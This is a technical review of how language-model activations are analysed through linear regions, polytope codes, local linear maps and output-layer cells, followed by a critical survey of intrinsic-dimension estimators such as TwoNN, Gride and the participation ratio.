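In a mixture-of-experts model, the hard partition is part of the architecture. Such a model replaces the single MLP of a layer with $E$ smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses $k$ of them for each token. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the usual design, in which the router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i\cdot n + c_i$ and picks the $k$ highest. The layer then sums the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores.

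Each possible set of chosen experts corresponds to one convex cell, bounded by hyperplanes where a chosen and an unchosen expert have equal scores. With $E$ experts and $k$ active, there are at most $\binom{E}{k}$ cells, which is 28 for 8 experts with 2 active and about $4\times10^{14}$ for 256 experts with 8 active. All of these cells occur if the router's weight vectors are linearly independent, because the scores can then take any combination of values.

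If the experts are plain ReLU MLPs with $m_e$ hidden units each, the $k$ active ones add up to $k\,m_e$ hyperplanes inside a cell. The layer then has at most

$$\binom{E}{k}\,R(k\,m_e,\,D)$$

regions in $D$ dimensions. For 4 experts with 3 units each, 2 of them active, and two inputs, the bound is $6\times22=132$. A single MLP with the same 6 active units has at most 22. Su and colleagues prove that the bound gives the right order of growth.

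They count the boundaries and ignore the softmax weights, which vary inside each cell. Because of these weights, the output of a layer with two or more active experts is not affine within a cell, even if every expert is. The cells are still exact, and the layer's output generally jumps at their boundaries, whereas at a ReLU boundary only the slope changes. The jump occurs because two experts that tie for the last active slot would receive the same weight but generally produce different outputs, and a token that crosses the boundary switches from one output to the other.

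## What the regions reveal in trained language models

Every ReLU MLP, even one with random weights, divides its input space into regions. To learn about a trained model's computation from its regions, we therefore have to measure a property that training changes. Training barely changes the number of regions, which is the obvious property to measure.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions in networks with random weights and biases, not the maximum that the counting formulas give. For $N$ hidden units in total and $D \le N$ inputs, they proved that a large cube of input space contains on average, per unit of volume, at most

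$$\frac{(TN)^D}{D!}$$

regions. The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the units' signals change and how tightly their biases cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, although the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with it.

The reason is easiest to see along a straight line through the input space, where a region ends when some unit's signal crosses zero. One unit can create many regions only if its signal crosses zero many times. That takes very steep signals or a carefully placed bias, and neither is likely with random weights, so each unit adds only a few regions to a given length of line. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that the same two researchers had already proved that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth.

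Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions through training. They trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units to memorise random points with random labels, a task where having many regions helps. The network would have about 148 million regions if every layer cut every existing region into as many pieces as possible. It started with about 4,600, roughly as many as a single layer of 96 units would have, and training never raised this by more than a small factor. These were small networks without attention, and Hanin and Rolnick had not checked residual networks. But if larger models behave similarly, the effect of training must be in where the boundaries between regions lie.

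### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed regions as the basic elements for explaining a network, partly because a single hidden unit often responds to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers interpret directions instead of units, but lengthening an internal vector without turning it can change the classifier's answer from cougar to cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and Black and colleagues hoped that region boundaries would mark that range.

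They label each region with a code, which is its sign pattern over one or more layers. They use the number of entries where two codes differ as a rough measure of how differently the network transforms two inputs. They make three predictions.

Black and colleagues first tested whether small groups of neighbouring regions have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. They clustered the codes of tokens in GPT-2 Small. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained synonyms for patients in medical trials. However, random boundaries would probably produce similar clusters. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the codes of vectors 18° apart differ in about 10% of entries, and those of vectors 90° apart in about half. Any grouping in the MLP's inputs therefore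 survives in the codes, even if the weights are random. Black and colleagues also found that directions extracted from the same activations mostly had a single meaning, so this test doesn't favour regions over directions.

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings. Density was measured for pairs of images as the number of differing code entries divided by the straight-line distance between the internal vectors. In a trained InceptionV1, it was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The gap was small but statistically clear, and it widened in later layers. An untrained network had no such gap, which makes this the best supported of the three predictions.

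Even so, the gap could arise without any learned placement of boundaries. For vectors of equal length, random hyperplanes through the origin produce about 10% more boundaries per unit of distance between two vectors 90° apart than between two 30° apart. If training only increased the angle between the classes, the density of boundaries between them would still rise. The comparison with the untrained network can't rule this out, because that network probably doesn't separate the classes. A better control would keep the trained activations and randomise only the later layers that define the boundaries.

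The third prediction was that the classifier's answer would change where a vector crosses many boundaries as it lengthens or shrinks. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the vector and the origin. But when they lengthened the vector, the answer also changed in places with few boundaries, so they called the prediction partly supported.

### Objections and replies

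Even the realised regions are far too numerous to interpret individually. Black and colleagues propose studying clusters of codes instead, but a cluster can mix several features. Critics asked how one would extract what photos of sunny days have in common and combine it with a photo of a duck. If features are directions, one can combine them by adding two vectors. The reply was that one might look for directions in the space of codes, though these would probably interfere with one another, and that the problem remained open. Critics also noted that clustering whole vectors doesn't test the claim about directions. A direct test would project the tokens onto one direction with several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own range of values.

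Another objection is that normalisation should lead training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Normalisation divides the whole stream vector by a single number that depends on all its features. If that rescaling could push the vector into a different region, a change in one feature could alter the meaning of the others. The researchers found this reasonable, and added that regions are much the same as directions if all boundaries pass through the origin. The boundaries in a single layer do so in MLPs without biases, such as Llama's, so that layer's regions can't mark the length at which a direction loses its meaning.

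Critics also pointed out that random networks have regions too, so a description in terms of regions can be mathematically correct without explaining anything. The researchers replied that they didn't deny that meaningful directions exist, and that regions matter for whatever a purely linear account leaves out. But the case for directions doesn't assume that the network is linear. It holds that nonlinear layers turn some meaningful directions into others, and that this step needs explaining. Regions would be useful if the on-off states of particular units explained it.

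### Default units and exceptions in GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) looked for such units in GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each layer has an ungated MLP with 3,072 hidden units and GELU activation.

Balogh first tested whether the nonlinear part of the MLP is a simple smooth function. He fitted the best linear map from input to output, subtracted its prediction, and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7 in the 50 main directions of the input. On the tokens with the largest remainders, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Sorting the layer-9 tokens into clusters first didn't help. These results are weak evidence for Balogh's conclusion that the MLP makes discrete decisions. A full cubic polynomial in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients per output, but the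 fit used about 7,000 tokens. The polynomials would also fail to fit a smooth function that depends on many directions at once.

The on-off patterns are more informative. Balogh counted a unit as firing when its output exceeded 0.1, and compared the 25% of tokens with the smallest nonlinear remainders (near-linear) to the 5% with the largest (highly nonlinear). Seven units in layer 11, which he calls default-on, fire on 75% to 99% of the near-linear tokens but only 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Unit 2123, the exception unit, fires on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 81% of the highly nonlinear ones.

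He then grouped 500,000 tokens by how many default-on units fire. The last column gives the increase in perplexity when he deleted the layer's entire MLP output for the tokens in that group:

| Default-on units firing | Share of tokens | Unit 2123 fires | Length of MLP output | Cost of deleting the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | +43.3% |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | +31.6% |
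| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | +19.1% |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | +14.7% |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | +10.1% |

Seven on-off signs thus predict how much a token's prediction depends on the MLP. Balogh interprets the pattern as a routing rule in which a token needs little nonlinear processing if the default units agree and is otherwise handled by the exception path.

Some of the supporting numbers are only modestly above simple baselines. Of the tokens on which unit 2123 or default unit 2 fires, 95.7% activate only one of the two. One fires on 11% of tokens and the other on 78%, so the figure would be 89% even if they fired independently. Balogh also reports that the on-off states of eight units identify the most nonlinear quarter of tokens with 79.2% accuracy, about the same as their exact activations (78.8%), but always answering "not in that quarter" would score 75%.

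Balogh ran two controls. In 1,000 random groups of seven frequently firing units and one rarely firing unit, the rare unit's firing rate varied by at most 54 percentage points depending on how many of the other seven fired, compared with 94 in the real group. In an untrained GPT-2 Small, unit 2123 fired on about 78% of tokens however many of the seven fired, and the length of the MLP output didn't vary either. So the pattern depends on training. But Balogh had chosen the original eight units for their large differences between near-linear and nonlinear tokens, whereas the random groups matched them only in firing rate. Unit 2123 is also an arbitrary unit in the untrained network, so a fairer comparison would use the most extreme units there, chosen by the same procedure.

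Setting unit 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on for tokens where all seven default units fire had no measurable effect. This causal test is the most important result for the routing interpretation, because it shows that the unit indicates what the layer is doing but does not control it. Deleting the MLP shows that the whole layer matters more for some tokens, which one could also have guessed from the length of its output.

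Balogh didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he tested only the units with the same numbers as those in GPT-2 Small. Unit 2123 in one model is unrelated to unit 2123 in another, so that result neither confirms nor refutes the idea. Within GPT-2 Small, he found similar default and exception units in layer 0 and most of the last five layers, but not in layers 4 to 6.

### Replacing an MLP with a single linear map

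If the choice of region matters a great deal, one linear map for all tokens should be a poor substitute for an MLP. In a companion study, Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted such a map to 10,000 tokens and swapped it in for one layer at a time. The table gives the increase in perplexity:

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Costliest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
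| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The tests left out layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium and covered only five or six layers in the three smaller Pythia models. In many middle layers, replacing the MLP with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, so the differences between their regions have a limited effect on the average prediction. A small increase doesn't always mean that the layer is nearly linear, though. In GPT-2 Small, deleting the last MLP raised perplexity by only 16.9%, because the residual stream still contains everything the earlier layers added. The increase from a linear replacement is therefore informative only when compared with the increase from deleting the same MLP.

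Balogh also trained a gate, a logistic classifier that selects either the linear map or the real MLP for each token. In the GPT-2 models, it sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while perplexity rose by less than 1%. But the gate identified suitable tokens with an AUC of only 54% to 61%. In a layer where replacing the MLP for every token raises perplexity by 2%, a gate that chose 40% of tokens at random would raise it by roughly 0.8%. So in layers where full replacement has little effect, the small rise in perplexity is due more to the layer than to the gate's choice of tokens.

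Balogh divided the vectors of GPT-2 Medium into 20 clusters at each of three layers, and none of the 60 clusters separated tokens that need the nonlinearity from tokens that don't. He also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, but their measured need in other Wikipedia articles was almost uncorrelated with the first measurement ($r = 0.04$). These results seem to conflict with the study of GPT-2 Small, which associates particular firing patterns with grammatical classes such as pronouns. They could both hold, because the two studies use different models and measure need differently, one by the size of the nonlinear remainder and the other by the change in prediction error.

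The companion study goes further and concludes that some nonlinear MLPs were harmful. After further training, GPT-2 Medium with four linear layers had a perplexity 10.2% below the original model's. But further training lowered the unmodified model's perplexity by 14.8%, so the linear layers alone did worse than no change. A version that kept a gate between the linear map and the MLP achieved a 17.3% reduction, 2.5 percentage points more than the unmodified model.

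### An exact linear map for one input

A transformer's output can also be written exactly as a linear function of its input, provided the map may change with every text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for models of up to 70 billion parameters. He runs a text through the model and records three kinds of number: the factors by which normalisation divides, the gate activations of the MLPs, and the attention weights. He then treats these as constants. Everything left is a matrix multiplication or a sum, so the output vector becomes

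$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token's vector $x_i$. The relative error is about one in a million, which is rounding error.

This map is valid only at the input used to compute it, whereas the affine map of a ReLU region is valid throughout the region. For example, freezing one factor of $x^2$ at $x=3$ gives the map "multiply by 3", which yields the correct value, 9. At $x=3.1$, the same map yields 9.3 instead of 9.61. It also has the wrong slope at $x=3$, 3 instead of 6.

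An exact map explains little by itself, because for any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$. The map also depends on which signals are frozen. For example, a gated unit that multiplies two signals, $n_1$ and $n_2$, outputs 6 at the input $(2,3)$. Freezing $n_1$ gives the map $2n_2$, which credits the whole output to $n_2$, while freezing $n_2$ gives $3n_1$, which credits it all to $n_1$. Both maps are exact at this point. Since the attention weights and gates enter as constants, the map can't explain why the model attended to a particular word or opened a particular gate, which is often what one wants to know.

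Golden also finds that the matrices have a very low effective rank, meaning that most of each matrix's effect comes from a few directions. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions correspond to "most", the predicted next word. The match between the output directions and "most" is almost inevitable, since the output vector is a sum of those directions and itself corresponds to "most".

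### Cells of the output layer

One partition in a language model has an unambiguous meaning. The output layer scores every token $j$ by $w_j \cdot z$, where $z$ is the final vector and $w_j$ the token's output vector, and the highest score determines the most likely next token. As with hard attention, this divides the space into a power diagram. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define a concept as one of these cells and a category, such as "pet", as a union of several. (A Laguerre diagram is another name for a power diagram.)

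To test the definition, they trained linear classifiers to tell animal words from plant words. In Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1% when a quantity from the cell represented each word and 12.1% with the whitened output vectors of Park and colleagues. In Gemma-2-2B, the cell quantity gave the higher error rate, 10.8% compared with 8.7%, so the results don't favour cells over vectors. Shuffling the categories raised the errors to about 50%, so the distinction between animals and plants is real.

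Ma and Wolfinger's second method, the Geometric Lens, assigns a meaning to a vector from the middle of the model. It passes the vector through the remaining layers, forcing the token to attend only to itself, and identifies the output cell that contains the result. They tried this on misleading prompts. In one, the model is told to imagine a world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then is asked which city the Louvre is in. The right answer is still Paris, but the models usually name one of the two swapped cities.

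On the prompts about Berlin, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 0% of the time, but reading its layer-20 vector with the Geometric Lens gave the right answer 36% of the time. The Logit Lens, which applies the output layer directly to that vector, scored 1%, and Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt, scored 2%. Across four models and three cities, the Geometric Lens was best or tied for best in all twelve comparisons, though its accuracy ranged from 6% to 61%.

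This is good evidence that the models' middle layers often contain the right answer before the output becomes wrong. It is weaker evidence for regions, because the method runs the rest of the network without context and never computes an MLP region. Ma and Wolfinger's theory of regions in the middle layers also requires piecewise linear activations, so for current models it relies on a ReLU approximation. They leave causal intervention to future work.

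### Regions, directions and sparse features on one benchmark

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did run interventions, and compared regions with directions and sparse autoencoder features on the same tasks. Their regions are clusters fitted to the residual stream, not the regions that an MLP's units create. They model a vector as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

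where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which vectors in that region vary, $z$ holds the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They fitted up to 32,000 such regions to 100 million vectors each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others a theme such as film genres.

In the benchmark, a method has to find the part of a vector that carries a given piece of information, such as the continent of a city. Researchers then change that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

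| Task and model | Principal directions | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions | DAS (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Country, Llama | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

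DAS learns a subspace from labelled examples. Local regions beat sparse features on every task, but part of the lead may come from the set-up, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions for this test on the benchmark's own training data and took the other methods' scores from earlier work. In an ablation on Gemma that kept only the centres of the regions, accuracy on continents stayed at 86%, but accuracy on multiple choice, where the information is the position of the right answer, fell from 80% to 39%. A vector's region is therefore enough to identify some information, while other information depends on where the vector lies within the region.

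Shafran and colleagues also steered the models' text by moving vectors towards a region's centre. In Gemma, the median score for fluent text on the intended topic was roughly double that from adding a sparse feature. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at one layer. Prompting the model worked better still, as did directions trained on labelled examples.

Interventions give the strongest evidence for subspaces learned from labels, and stronger evidence for fitted regions than for sparse features. They give much less evidence for the on-off codes of MLP units. These codes predict how much GPT-2 Small relies on a layer, and untrained networks lack the pattern. But Balogh's interventions removed a whole MLP or altered one unit, and neither isolates the effect of the code. One could isolate it by making two equally large changes to a token's vector, only one of which flips the relevant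 signs, and comparing their effects on the model's output.

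## What intrinsic dimension means and how it is estimated

A region describes where a single vector lies. Intrinsic dimension describes how a whole cloud of vectors spreads, such as the vectors that 10,000 texts produce at the same layer. Papers on neural networks use the name for at least four quantities, and the value of one doesn't determine the others:

| Quantity | What researchers compute it from | Example |
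|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (local) | Distances between neighbouring vectors | 2 for a rolled-up sheet |
| Linear dimension | Variance of the cloud along straight directions | 3 for the same sheet |
| Weight-space dimension | Training runs restricted to a few random directions | About 750 for a classifier of handwritten digits |
| Attention count | One token's attention weights | At least 32 per layer in Llama-2-7B |

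### A curve in six dimensions

A winding curve separates the first two quantities. Let $t$ run from 0 to $2\pi$ and take the points

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \cos 3t,\ \sin 3t).$$

A point on this curve can only move forwards or backwards, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But all six coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the linear dimension is 6. Adding the coordinates $\cos 4t$ and $\sin 4t$ would raise the linear dimension to 8 and leave the intrinsic dimension at 1.

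In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a curve of this kind in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream vectors at layer 2 over many tokens. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal directions account for 95% of their variance. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of about 6.

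A linear formula fitted to the stream vectors predicts the character count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), but the vectors could still lie on a curve. The formula only requires one direction in which the vectors advance steadily as the count rises, just as height alone gives your position on a spiral staircase. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single direction would not keep 150 counts distinct enough, that 150 perpendicular directions would be wasteful, and that a rippling curve in a few dimensions is a good compromise.

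They also tested whether the model uses the curve. When they replaced one count's average with another's inside the six-dimensional subspace, the model changed where it broke the line. Deleting the subspace did little damage except where the next token was a line break.

Only the averages, though, have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Individual token vectors also encode the current word and much else, so an estimator applied to the full vectors would give a much higher number. Classifiers trained to predict the count from these vectors are typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues could isolate the curve because they knew which variable to average by.

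### Directions in weight space

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use the term for the difficulty of a training task. Their first example has 1,000 weights and ten requirements: the first hundred weights must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. Each requirement removes one dimension of freedom, so the solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number removed:

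$$D = d_{\text{int}} + s, \qquad 1000 = 10 + 990.$$

For a real network nobody can calculate the dimension $s$ of the solution set, so Li and colleagues search for solutions in random subspaces. They fix the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and train only the $d$ numbers in $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z.$$

If the solution set is flat, a random $d$-dimensional subspace almost surely meets it once $d$ reaches the intrinsic dimension $d_{\text{int}}$, and almost surely misses it when $d$ is smaller. "Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" therefore raises $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions. Across 20 networks for this task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the measured dimension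 varied by a factor of only 1.33.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to fine-tuning language models. BERT-Base needed about 1,600 trained numbers to learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases, while the larger RoBERTa-Large needed only about 200. Across many models, larger ones tended to need fewer.

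The 90% threshold makes these figures look more impressive than they are. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the restricted version has to reach only 76.5%, and guessing gives 50% on a balanced task with two answers. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimiser. In its experiments, networks with most of their weights deleted often reached a low error with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed, so the random-subspace method doesn't find the smallest possible number of parameters.

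A low weight-space dimension means very many settings of the weights solve the task. It does not limit how many directions the model's internal vectors spread in.

### From balls to neighbour distances

If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a disc quadruples the number of points inside it. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^d$. Curvature hardly matters in a small enough ball, because a small piece of a curved sheet is nearly flat.

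The pointwise dimension turns this into a definition. Let $p_x(r)$ be the probability that a random point of the cloud lies within distance $r$ of $x$. In the form that Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give, the dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log p_x(r)}{\log r}.$$

If $p_x(r) = c\,r^d$, the numerator is $\log c + d\log r$, and $\log c$ becomes negligible as $r$ shrinks. The dimension can differ from place to place. A solid ball with a thread attached has dimension 3 inside the ball and 1 on the thread.

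With a finite sample, $r$ can't shrink to zero, because the ball would eventually contain no other points. The usual estimators instead take a ball just large enough to reach a near neighbour, assume the density of points is constant inside it, and infer $d$ from the distances within it.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, use the distances $T_1 \le \dots \le T_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the density is constant, each of the closer neighbours lies within a fraction $u$ of the distance $T_k$ with probability $u^d$. It follows that $\log(T_k/T_j)$ is $1/d$ on average, so one takes the average and inverts it:

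$$\hat d = \frac{1}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{(\log T_k-\log T_1)+\dots+(\log T_k-\log T_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

For neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the three logarithms are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11. They average 0.385, so the estimate is 1/0.385, or about 2.6. With so few neighbours, this formula tends to overestimate the dimension. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ corrects the bias, which lowers the estimate here to 1.7.

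To get one number for the cloud, Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points and over $k$ from 10 to 20. Researchers now usually follow MacKay and Ghahramani's suggestion to average the logarithms over all points before inverting. The order matters because a point whose neighbours are almost equally far away can dominate an average of estimates by producing a very large one, but it barely affects an average of logarithms.

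The TwoNN estimator, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only two neighbours per point, so the density has to be constant over the smallest possible ball. For each point, let $\mu$ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. The ratio exceeds $t$ when the first neighbour lies within $1/t$ of the second neighbour's distance, which has probability $t^{-d}$. If $F(t)$ is the share of ratios up to $t$, then

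$$F(t) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad -\log(1 - F(t)) = d\,\log t.$$

Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, plot the left side of the second equation against $\log t$, and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. One can also apply maximum likelihood, which gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}$$

for $N$ points. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the point where $F = 0.5$, the median ratio: $\hat d = \log 2 / \log \mu_{\text{median}}$.

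The average ratio is $d/(d-1)$, so the average gap between the two neighbours translates into a dimension as follows:

| Second neighbour farther by, on average | Dimension |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 5% | 21 |
| 2.5% | 41 |
| 1% | 101 |

A gap of 5% means a dimension of about 20, and halving the gap roughly doubles the dimension. When the dimension is high, the estimate depends on very small differences in distance.

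TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers, it gave only 6.05, because a few points had extremely large ratios. When Facco and colleagues dropped the largest 10% of ratios, the cloud's estimate rose to 22.16 and the sheet's didn't change. Dropping the largest 10% has since become common practice.

Gride extends TwoNN to neighbours farther away. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derived the distribution of the ratio $\mu$ between the distances to the $n_2$-th and the $n_1$-th neighbour:

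$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{\mu}\cdot\frac{u^{n_1}\,(1-u)^{n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}, \qquad u = \mu^{-d}, \quad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. For the first two neighbours this reduces to the TwoNN formula. In general no closed formula gives $d$, so a program searches for the value that fits the observed ratios best.

A common choice is $n_2 = 2n_1$, so the ball that reaches the farther neighbour contains twice as many points as the ball that reaches the nearer one. For large $n_1$, the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller is therefore close to $2^{1/d}$, which is the doubling rule for the sheet in reverse.

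### Measures of linear dimension

Linear dimension needs no neighbours, only the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the cloud along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$. The spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread, and the participation ratio converts the same shares into a number of directions:

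$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

The exponential $e^H$ is also a number of directions. These are the two formulas given earlier as alternatives to the attention count, with shares of variance in place of attention weights. The effective rank, defined earlier for attention outputs, is the exponential of the entropy too, but its shares come from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots gives weak directions more influence, as these three clouds show:

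| Cloud | Effective rank | $e^H$ | Participation ratio | Directions for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six-dimensional curve above | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two directions, singular values 3 and 1 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1 |
| One direction with half the variance, 1,000 sharing the rest | 928 | 63 | 4.0 | 801 |

The measures agree when the variance is spread evenly but differ greatly in the last row. Two linear dimensions can therefore be compared only if they were computed with the same formula.

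Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than these numbers. Levina and Bickel generated Gaussian clouds in five dimensions with the same correlation between every pair of coordinates. At a correlation of 0.9, one direction holds 92% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.18. The cloud still varies in all five directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 5. Their estimate fell only when the correlation was very close to 1.

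Levina and Bickel blur the distinction between intrinsic and linear dimension in another test. They estimated a dimension of 3.1 for 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, and called this reasonable because it takes several basic images to represent the different poses. But the number of basic images is a linear dimension. The frames of a single smooth rotation form a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many images it takes to build them, so noise in the video or too few frames is a better explanation for the 3.1.

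### Choices that change the estimate

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) observes that there are many estimators but little guidance on using them reliably. For language models, the first choice is which vectors make up the point cloud. Many researchers take the last token of each text, because under causal attention only that token can draw on the whole text. Schulte and Rügamer did so with 10,000 prompts. Others take all tokens of a single prompt, which gives a different kind of cloud. In Llama-3.1-8B, Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts hardly changed with depth, whereas earlier work they cite on Llama models found that it rose between tokens of the same prompt.

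In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead collected a vector at every step while models wrote answers to school mathematics problems. Successive steps share nearly all their text, so a vector's nearest neighbours may come from the same answer. The estimate would then partly describe how the vectors change during one answer rather than how answers differ. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a low dimension in the middle layers. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a peak in the middle-to-deep layers. The two studies also used different models and estimators, so the sampling may not explain the difference in results.

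The TwoNN ratio is undefined for repeated vectors, because the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. This happens before the first layer of Llama, where all texts that end in the same token have the same last vector. One has to remove these duplicates before computing the ratio.

Sample size affects the estimate because it sets the scale at which dimension is measured. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. In subsamples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave 2, the dimension of the plane. In larger samples, the nearest neighbours were so close that the noise was no longer negligible, and the estimate rose. Adding data can therefore change which directions count, as well as make the estimate more accurate. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

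Gride can vary the scale without discarding data. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, tested it on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions, whose true dimension without the noise is 1:

| Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
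| 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

The intervals are narrow even where the estimate is far from 1, because they cover only random sampling error and assume the constant-density model is correct. The last row also depends on neighbourhoods that contain 30% of the points. Someone who didn't know the true dimension couldn't tell from these four rows whether the estimate had stopped falling.

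In high dimensions, even a much larger sample barely reduces the distance to the nearest neighbour. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, this distance shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so a hundred times as many points makes it ten times smaller in 2 dimensions but only 21% smaller in 20. The neighbours stay so far away that the density is no longer constant over the distance to them.

The estimate is usually too low. For example, if 10,000 points are drawn from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the distances from a typical point to the others cluster around 45, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The nearest neighbour is about 41 away and the second about 0.2 farther, a gap of roughly 0.5%, so TwoNN gives a dimension of around 190 instead of 1,000.

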